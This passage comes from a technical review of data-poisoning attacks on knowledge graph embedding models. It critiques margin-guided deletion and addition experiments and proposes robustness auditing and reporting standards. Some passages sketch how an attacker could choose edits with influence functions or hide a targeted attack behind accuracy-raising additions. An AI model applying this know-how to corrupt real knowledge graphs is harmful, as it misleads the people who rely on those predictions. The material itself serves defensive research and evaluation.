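| CoDEx-S | 15.3 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 14.6 | 19.1 / 19.1 | 17.7 / 15.5 | 16.2 / 8.5 | 17.0 / 12.9 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 12.9 / 12.3 | 12.0 / 16.0 | 11.5 / 25.3 | 6.5 / 5.9 | 11.6 / 17.8 | 13.7 / 13.8 |
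| WN18RR | 17.9 / 30.6 | 22.3 / 32.8 | 37.3 / 33.2 | 21.5 / 27.3 | 14.7 / 17.0 | 18.1 / 17.4 |

Memariani and colleagues find that the most harmful deletions usually come from the three middle regions and rarely from the random baseline. They give the same explanation as in the first paper, that the model has learned the facts in these regions well enough to use them but has little other evidence for them.

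Each figure in the table is the worst result among six strategies, including random deletion, and the strategy that produced it varies by cell. An attacker who chose one strategy in advance would do less damage on average. Three of the six strategies use middle regions, so one of these would come first in half of the cells by chance, even if all six were equally harmful. The paper does not test whether its finding about the middle regions exceeds that rate.

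Hiding the victim's scores hardly hinders the attacker. In the table, selection by surrogates did more harm than selection by the victim's own scores in 18 cells, less in 19, and the same in five. On WN18RR, it did more harm to four of the six models. An average over several models may be a better measure of how well the graph supports a fact than one model's scores, but Memariani and colleagues do not name the surrogates or test this explanation.

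### One run per configuration

The total of 5,082 counts every configuration once, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. This matters if MRR varies much between identical runs. *Link Prediction or Perdition* reports standard deviations over five seeds that are below 1 per cent of the mean MRR for DistMult and ComplEx on both WN18RR and FB15k-237. For RotatE on WN18RR, the mean MRR was 0.326 and the standard deviation was 0.039, or 12 per cent of the mean. With that much variation, an 18 per cent fall in a single run could easily be due to chance.

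Those models had other hyperparameters, and the runs in *Mind The Margins* seem less stable even for ComplEx. On FB15k-237, ComplEx's MRR fell by at most 19.6 per cent when Memariani and colleagues deleted 8 per cent of the facts, but by at most 11.2 per cent when they deleted 10 per cent. On WN18RR, DistMult's MRR fell by at most 13.4 per cent at a 2 per cent budget and 8.6 per cent at 4 per cent. Differences of this size between runs could easily change which region comes first.

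The results on UMLS are more regular, as MRR falls further with every increase in the budget for all six models. Deletions therefore clearly lower accuracy, but the order of the regions is less certain.

### Keci's fall of 60.9 per cent

The largest fall in the study is Keci's on FB15k-237, at 60.9 per cent under both methods of selection. The two figures would be unlikely to match if they came from one of the margin regions. One method ranks 272,115 facts by Keci's own margins and the other by the surrogates' average ranks, so they would almost certainly delete different sets of facts.

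Random deletion, however, does not use margins, so one random run can serve as the baseline for both methods. The two methods appear to share random runs in other cells too. At the 8 per cent budget on NELL-995-h100, DistMult, ComplEx and Keci fall by the same amounts under both methods (11.9, 18.1 and 19.4 per cent). The 60.9 per cent therefore most likely comes from random deletion. In that case, no margin region did as much harm to Keci at this budget, and the study's most striking number does not support choosing facts by margin.

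The 60.9 per cent fall in Keci's MRR may not be good evidence about random deletion either. With the victim's own scores, none of the six strategies lowered Keci's MRR by more than 12.3 per cent at the 8 per cent budget, so such a large jump after a few more deletions looks like a failed training run. In the first paper, with six seeds, random replacement of 6 per cent of the facts in FB15k-237 lowered Keci's MRR by 9.3 per cent.

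Keci's results on WN18RR warrant similar caution. Deleting 2 per cent of the facts lowered its MRR by 36.6 per cent, almost as much as deleting 10 per cent did. The most harmful group of replacements in the first paper lowered it by 9.2 per cent at the same budget, although each replacement removes a true fact and adds a false one.

### Additions that lower accuracy

When the attack used the victim model's own scores and a budget of 10 per cent, the most harmful additions lowered MRR by 0.1 to 14.2 per cent. Deletions did more harm in 41 of the 42 combinations of graph and model. In the rule-based attack of 2024, by contrast, additions lowered the MRR of several models on WN18RR more than deletions did. Those additions followed systematically from false rules, whereas the additions here are separate errors, which a model may tolerate more easily.

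The most damaging additions came most often from the Lowest region and other low-margin candidates. A triple such as (James Cameron, direct, Carbohydrate) contradicts what the model has learned, and training on it pulls the vectors of both entities out of place. This pattern is more convincing than the one for deletions, because Lowest is one of six strategies and would come first by chance in only a sixth of the cells.

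### Additions that raise accuracy

Adding high-margin triples often raised MRR. The table gives the largest percentage rise at the 10 per cent budget. Figures before the slash are for attacks guided by the victim's own scores, and figures after it are for attacks guided by surrogates. A zero means that none of the six strategies raised MRR.

| | DistMult | ComplEx | Keci | MuRE | TransH | RotatE |
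|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 4.3 / 4.4 | 1.0 / 6.4 | 4.6 / 9.4 | 4.0 / 3.8 | 18.2 / 3.9 | 2.2 / 1.2 |
| KINSHIP | 1.7 / 6.3 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 6.0 / 2.3 | 2.5 / 2.6 |
| UMLS | 0.2 / 2.6 | 4.4 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 3.3 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.5 / 3.6 | 2.7 / 9.1 | 5.9 / 7.9 | 0.9 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| CoDEx-S | 11.4 / 9.8 | 9.7 / 10.4 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 5.7 / 1.6 | 3.5 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 2.6 |
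| NELL-995-h100 | 3.7 / 12.9 | 8.3 / 20.0 | 3.1 / 17.0 | 6.9 / 12.2 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.6 |
| WN18RR | 0.2 / 9.0 | 7.5 / 8.7 | 0.0 / 8.4 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 6.6 |

Many of these rises are small enough that choosing the best of six single runs could produce them by chance. The rises for NELL-995-h100 with surrogates are harder to attribute to chance, because they grow steadily with the budget. ComplEx gained 4.1 per cent at the smallest budget, then 10.2, 12.4, 14.5 and 20.0 per cent as the budget increased.

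Memariani and colleagues attribute the gains to the incompleteness of knowledge graphs. A competitor with a very high score may be a true fact that the graph lacks, as with the film Aliens in the example. They call the procedure a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. They do not report how many of the added triples were true.

Some of the added triples may be test facts, since the attacker only checks them against the training graph. The selection doesn't use the test set, so this would not be cheating. Nor would it much improve the model's result on the query that produced the triple, because a best-scoring competitor that is a test fact already ranks first once evaluators filter out the other known answers. Any gain would have to come from the reverse query or from other facts about the same entities.

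Surrogates can select true facts that the victim ranks low, which would pass on to the victim what other models have learned. This could explain why surrogates did much better on the two sparsest graphs. On WN18RR, selection with Keci's own scores did not improve it at any budget, while selection by surrogates improved it at every budget, by 4.0 to 8.4 per cent.

These gains are a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A false triple that the model scores as plausible is more likely to pass an automatic check, but plausible additions also tend to raise accuracy. In the first paper, Memariani and colleagues propose that a future attacker could delete a chosen fact and insert a high-scoring false alternative. The second paper's results suggest that the inserted triple might undo part of the damage. An attacker who knows the triple is false could still do better than the experiment,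 which probably added a mixture of true and false triples.

### Edits as a way to find influential facts

Memariani and colleagues present their margin-guided edits more as a diagnostic tool than as an attack, and place the work between targeted and untargeted attacks. The attribution methods of Bhardwaj and colleagues explain one chosen prediction, and untargeted attacks measure a general decline. Memariani and colleagues aim to find which facts influence the model broadly and what they have in common. They call a triple "attack-relevant" if deleting or adding it substantially changes ranking performance, for better or worse.

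The purpose has changed, since edits that raise accuracy help someone who maintains a graph rather than an attacker. A maintainer could treat high-margin candidates as possible missing facts and check them before adding them. The method is still untargeted in form, because it has no target facts and Memariani and colleagues measure its effect on the whole test set.

As with the rule-based attack, the results show the combined effect of many edits, not the influence of individual facts. Even at the smallest budget, the attack deletes about 1,740 triples at once from WN18RR and 32 from Nations. Retraining after every deletion is impractical on FB15k-237, but Nations has only 1,592 training facts, so one could delete each fact separately, retrain, and compare the effect with the fact's margin.

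## Measuring robustness against each kind of attack

Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted 100 facts from WN18RR and lowered DistMult's MRR by 75 per cent, measured on 100 facts that the attacker knew in advance. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues deleted about 8,700 facts from the same graph and lowered the same model's MRR by at most 30.6 per cent, measured on all 3,134 test facts, none of which the attacker could see. Because the two percentages were measured on different facts, the smaller one does not show that the second attack is weaker.

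### The two procedures side by side

| | Targeted, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues | Untargeted, as in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts evaluated | 100 test facts | All test facts (20,466 on FB15k-237) |
| How the experimenter chooses them | At random from those the model ranks first | No selection |
| What the attacker knows about them | Everything | Nothing |
| Budget | One edit per target, 100 in total | 5 to 25% of the training graph (about 13,600 to 68,000 edits on FB15k-237) |
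| Where the edits may go | Facts sharing an entity with the target | Anywhere |
| Random baseline | Random edits near the targets, and random edits anywhere | Random edits anywhere |
| Retraining | New model on the edited graph | New model on the edited graph |
| Reported numbers | MRR and Hits@1 on the targets | MRR and Hits@10 on the whole test set |

Researchers vary the details. Zhang and colleagues drew their targets from the test set regardless of rank, so MRR on the targets started between 0.19 and 0.44 instead of at 1.00. Memariani and colleagues report a relative change:

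change in % = 100 · (MRR after − MRR before) / MRR before

Reporting the drop in MRR as a percentage of the starting value helps to compare models that start at different values, but it can reverse their ranking by absolute drop. A model that falls from 0.10 to 0.05 loses 50 per cent, and one that falls from 0.50 to 0.40 loses 20 per cent, although the second loses twice as much MRR.

An attack's advantage over random deletion also depends on the random baseline. For DistMult on WN18RR, the MRR on Bhardwaj and colleagues' targets was 0.97 after random deletions anywhere in the graph, 0.87 after random deletions near the targets, and 0.25 after the best attack. The attack's advantage is therefore 0.72 over the first baseline and 0.62 over the second. In an untargeted test, the random baseline removes thousands of facts and does considerable harm by itself.

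Even two targeted results from the same paper may not be comparable. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew separate targets for each model, so their results for DistMult and TransE concern different facts. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using only facts that all their victim models ranked first.

### Damage per edit

A 10 per cent budget on FB15k-237 allows about 27,211 edits, or 272 times as many as one edit for each of 100 targets. An obvious correction is to divide the damage by the number of edits:

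damage per edit = (fall in MRR × number of facts evaluated) / number of edits

The numerator is the total reciprocal rank that the evaluated facts lose. The table applies the formula to deletions against DistMult. The targeted figures come from the best white-box attacks under the corrected protocol of Betz and colleagues, with the retrained model as the starting point. The untargeted figures come from the rule-based attack of Zhao and colleagues.

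| | Facts evaluated | Edits | Fall in MRR | Damage per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| WN18RR, untargeted | 3,134 | 8,683 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| FB15k-237, targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| FB15k-237, untargeted | 20,466 | 27,211 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

Per edit, the targeted attack did about 36 times as much damage as the untargeted attack on WN18RR, but less than three times as much on FB15k-237. This comparison is more informative than comparing the percentages directly, but it depends on how many facts the experimenter tests. If WN18RR had twice as many test facts of the same kind, the untargeted figure would double even though the attack was the same. Leaving out the number of facts doesn't help, because the targeted figure would then halve whenever the experimenter doubled both the targets and the edits.

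An average per edit also does not show how damage grows with the budget. On UMLS, the most harmful deletions by Memariani and colleagues lowered DistMult's MRR by 7.6 per cent at a 2 per cent budget and by 24.7 per cent at 10 per cent, so each deletion did about one and a half times as much damage on average at the smaller budget. Other edits may work only in combination. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a group of training facts supports each prediction on FB15k-237. If any one of five facts is enough to support a prediction, the prediction fails only once all five are deleted. A test with one edit per target would then record no damage.

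Edits also differ in their risk of detection. The indirect attack of Zhang and colleagues uses up to 60 additions per target to make detection harder, but damage per edit does not measure concealment.

Plotting damage against the number of edits would avoid some of these problems. Experimenters could run an untargeted attack with only 100 edits and a targeted attack with several thousand, so that the two curves overlap.

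### How overall MRR hides a targeted attack

Suppose an attacker pushes 10 of the 20,466 test facts in FB15k-237 from rank 1 to rank 1,000. Counting one query per fact, each loses 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999, so

fall in MRR = 10 × 0.999 / 20,466 ≈ 0.0005

If ten correct answers became practically impossible to find, TransE's MRR in Zhao and colleagues' experiment would drop from 0.2936 to 0.2931, or by 0.17 per cent. A table with two decimal places would show no change.

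Repeated runs would hardly help. Suppose MRR varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002, or about 0.7 per cent of its mean. The experimenter would need 128 runs on the unedited graph and another 128 on the edited one for a fall of 0.0005 to equal two standard errors. The experimenter could detect the attack after a handful of runs by looking at the ranks of the ten facts instead.

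The attacker could push down about 60 such facts before the overall MRR fell by 1 per cent, and about 300 before it fell by 5 per cent. Memariani and colleagues, in their paper on confidence scores, judge an attack by whether the fall in MRR reaches a threshold. If that threshold were 5 per cent, an attack that succeeded completely on 250 targets would be classed as ineffective. The criterion is reasonable for an untargeted attack but unsuitable for a targeted one.

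Smaller test sets make the damage easier to see. Nations has only 201 test facts, so the same ten losses would lower its MRR by 0.05. Reporting results separately for each relation helps for the same reason. If all ten facts share a relation with 100 test facts, that relation's MRR falls by 0.1.

### What a test on well-predicted facts leaves out

The opposite error is to judge a whole model by a few facts that it predicts well. Suppose a test set has 1,000 facts, of which the model ranks 200 first and 800 fifth, for an MRR of 0.36. An attack lowers the 800 to rank 50 without affecting the other 200. The overall MRR falls to 0.216, a loss of 40 per cent. An experimenter who chose only targets that the model ranked first would measure an MRR of 1.00 both before and after the attack.

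Facts that a model ranks first may also differ in kind from the rest. Most of Bhardwaj and colleagues' 15 targets for TransE on WN18RR described hierarchies, so they provide little evidence of how TransE would handle attacks on other relations.

The certified radius in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* starts from individual queries but covers the whole test set. The procedure adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the entity vectors and repeats the query 1,000 times. From the results it computes a lower bound p on the probability of a correct answer. If p is above one half, the radius is

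radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At p = 0.84, for example, the radius is about σ. No shorter shift of the vector should then change the answer that the model gives most often under noise. On FB15k-237, TransE had a positive radius for 19 per cent of test facts, and the best model had one for 27 per cent.

An experimenter could report this radius for both chosen targets and the full test set. Neither number would show that a model is robust to data poisoning, because retraining on an edited graph moves all the vectors at once and by an unknown distance.

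### Published attacks by goal and access

| Goal | White-box access | Score access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change chosen facts | Zhang and colleagues; Pezeshkpour and colleagues; Bhardwaj and colleagues, with instance attribution; Bhardwaj and colleagues, with decoys | Banerjee and colleagues | Betz and colleagues; *MaSS*; Yang and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Change a class of queries | – | – | Xi and colleagues |
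| Lower overall accuracy | – | Memariani and colleagues, with confidence scores; Memariani and colleagues, with margins | Zhao and colleagues; Memariani and colleagues, with surrogates; random edits to the graph |

Attacks that invert labels or add noise to the parameters do not fit in the table, because the attacker needs write access to the training program. Authors also define the columns differently. Memariani and colleagues class the attack by Banerjee and colleagues as black-box, although its agent learns from changes in the target's score.

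No attack in the table uses white-box access to lower overall accuracy, so the experiments may underestimate how much harm a well-informed untargeted attacker could do. Such an attacker could set aside some training facts as a private test set and use influence functions to find the other training facts that support them. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about one pass through the training data for each target, but an attacker interested only in the total effect could first add up the gradients of all the private test facts and then make roughly one pass for the entire set.

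### Which attacker a defender should expect

Anyone can read a public graph such as Wikidata and edit much of it, but outsiders usually cannot inspect the models that companies train on it. The likely attacker therefore has only black-box access to the model. The size of the graph favours targeted attacks. In a graph of 100 million triples, an untargeted attack with a 2 per cent budget would make two million edits, which other editors would probably notice. A targeted attack may need only a few edits even in a graph that large, depending on how many facts support the prediction. Broad damage to a public graph seems more likely to come from a faulty bulk import or a bot.

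In a recommender, an attacker often knows only half of the fact. A seller promoting a product knows the product but not the customers, so the target is a class of queries. Sharma and colleagues list unfair promotion of items as a possible consequence of poisoning. To detect it, the operator can count how many customers have each product in their top ten before and after retraining. If a product goes from 50 customers to 5,000 without an obvious reason, the operator should check the facts about it, even if overall accuracy is unchanged. An untargeted attack would suit a competitor who wants to worsen all the recommendations.

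Zhao and colleagues mention cybersecurity graphs as frequent targets of attack. An intruder might want to hide one vulnerability or promote a useless remedy. Sam's motive in the fraud detection example is similar. A single wrong answer can do a lot of damage in these systems, so their operators should first test robustness against targeted attacks and attacks on classes of queries. They also need to consider a saboteur who wants analysts to stop trusting the database altogether.

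### Auditing important facts and monitoring overall accuracy

An operator can keep a list of important predictions with verified answers and check their ranks after each retraining. This can reveal a targeted attack wherever in the graph the edits were made. Inspecting the training facts about a prediction's two entities misses indirect edits, but Zhang and colleagues argue that users of a very large graph can realistically check little more than those facts. However, a fall in rank does not show which edits caused it.

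An audit also misses attacks on predictions it does not check. Suppose an operator audits 500 randomly chosen facts out of 20,466, and an attacker who does not know which were chosen damages ten. The audit has about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. Choosing facts by importance raises that chance if the attacker targets the same ones.

Monitoring overall accuracy can reveal broad damage to facts that nobody listed. This is easier in experiments, where the test facts stay clean. An operator who draws new test facts from a live graph may include false triples and miss true ones that an attacker has deleted, so the operator needs a fixed test set of verified facts. The operator also needs a fixed reference model, because an attacker can spread the edits over many updates. If each of 12 updates lowers MRR by 1 per cent, no single drop looks alarming, but the total loss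 is about 11 per cent.

A stable or rising MRR does not rule out a targeted attack. In *Mind The Margins*, adding triples with high margins often raised MRR. An attacker could add some of these triples to cancel the small overall loss from a targeted attack.

A defence may work against one kind of attack and fail against the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest training an ensemble of models on subsets of the graph, so that no prediction depends on only a few triples. If an operator divides FB15k-237 into five parts and trains a model on each, one deletion affects only one model. An untargeted attack with a 10 per cent budget could affect all five, with about 5,400 edits in each part. The ensemble would also do little to protect a prediction that depends on a single fact, as many seem to on WN18RR, because four of the five models would never have seen that fact.

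### Which attack is more realistic

Several researchers prefer to study untargeted attacks because they consider them more realistic. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Memariani and colleagues call targeted attacks "less practical" because the attacker is assumed to know both the facts and the model in advance. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism and add that an attacker often does not know how others will use the trained vectors.

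But real attackers often want one particular outcome, as Sam does, and the black-box attacks on chosen facts don't require knowledge of the model. The untargeted setting also assumes an unrealistic number of edits. Even the smallest budget that Memariani and colleagues tested means thousands of edits to FB15k-237.

Someone who edits a public graph may not know which companies train models on it or what they predict. This uncertainty affects untargeted attackers as well as targeted ones, because lower accuracy harms only those who rely on the predictions.

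In the paper on confidence scores, Memariani and colleagues give a better reason for using untargeted attacks. The outcome of a targeted attack depends strongly on the chosen targets, so it may not reveal broader weaknesses. This justifies testing models with untargeted attacks, whether or not anyone would carry one out. The dispute about real attackers rests largely on hypothetical scenarios, from which we cannot tell how common either kind of attacker is.

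### What a claim of robustness needs

A paper that claims robustness to both kinds of attack should report more than either standard procedure provides:

- Experimenters should evaluate every attack on both the chosen targets and the full test set. Zhao and colleagues did part of this when they tested their untargeted attack on highly ranked facts.
- The targets should include facts that the model ranks lower, and all models should face the same targets.
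- Each attack needs a random baseline with the same number of edits. A targeted attack needs one baseline near the targets and another across the whole graph.
- Several runs with different seeds, including runs on the unedited graph, are necessary to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of retraining. Experimenters should choose the attack strategy before they see the test results, because the most harmful of six strategies will look effective partly by chance.
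- Results for facts outside the target set should distinguish those that share an entity with a target from the rest. They should also give the number of facts that rose and the number that fell, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average.
- The paper should state the attacker's access and give the budget as a number of edits as well as a percentage.

This need not take an unusual amount of computing. Testing deletions on one model and one graph would require six conditions: the unedited graph, a targeted attack and its two random baselines, and an untargeted attack and its one random baseline. Running each condition with five seeds would take 30 training runs, and each trained model could be evaluated on both sets of facts without further training. Covering the six models and seven graphs in *Mind The Margins* would take 1,260 runs, about a quarter as many as the 5,082 configurations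 in that study.
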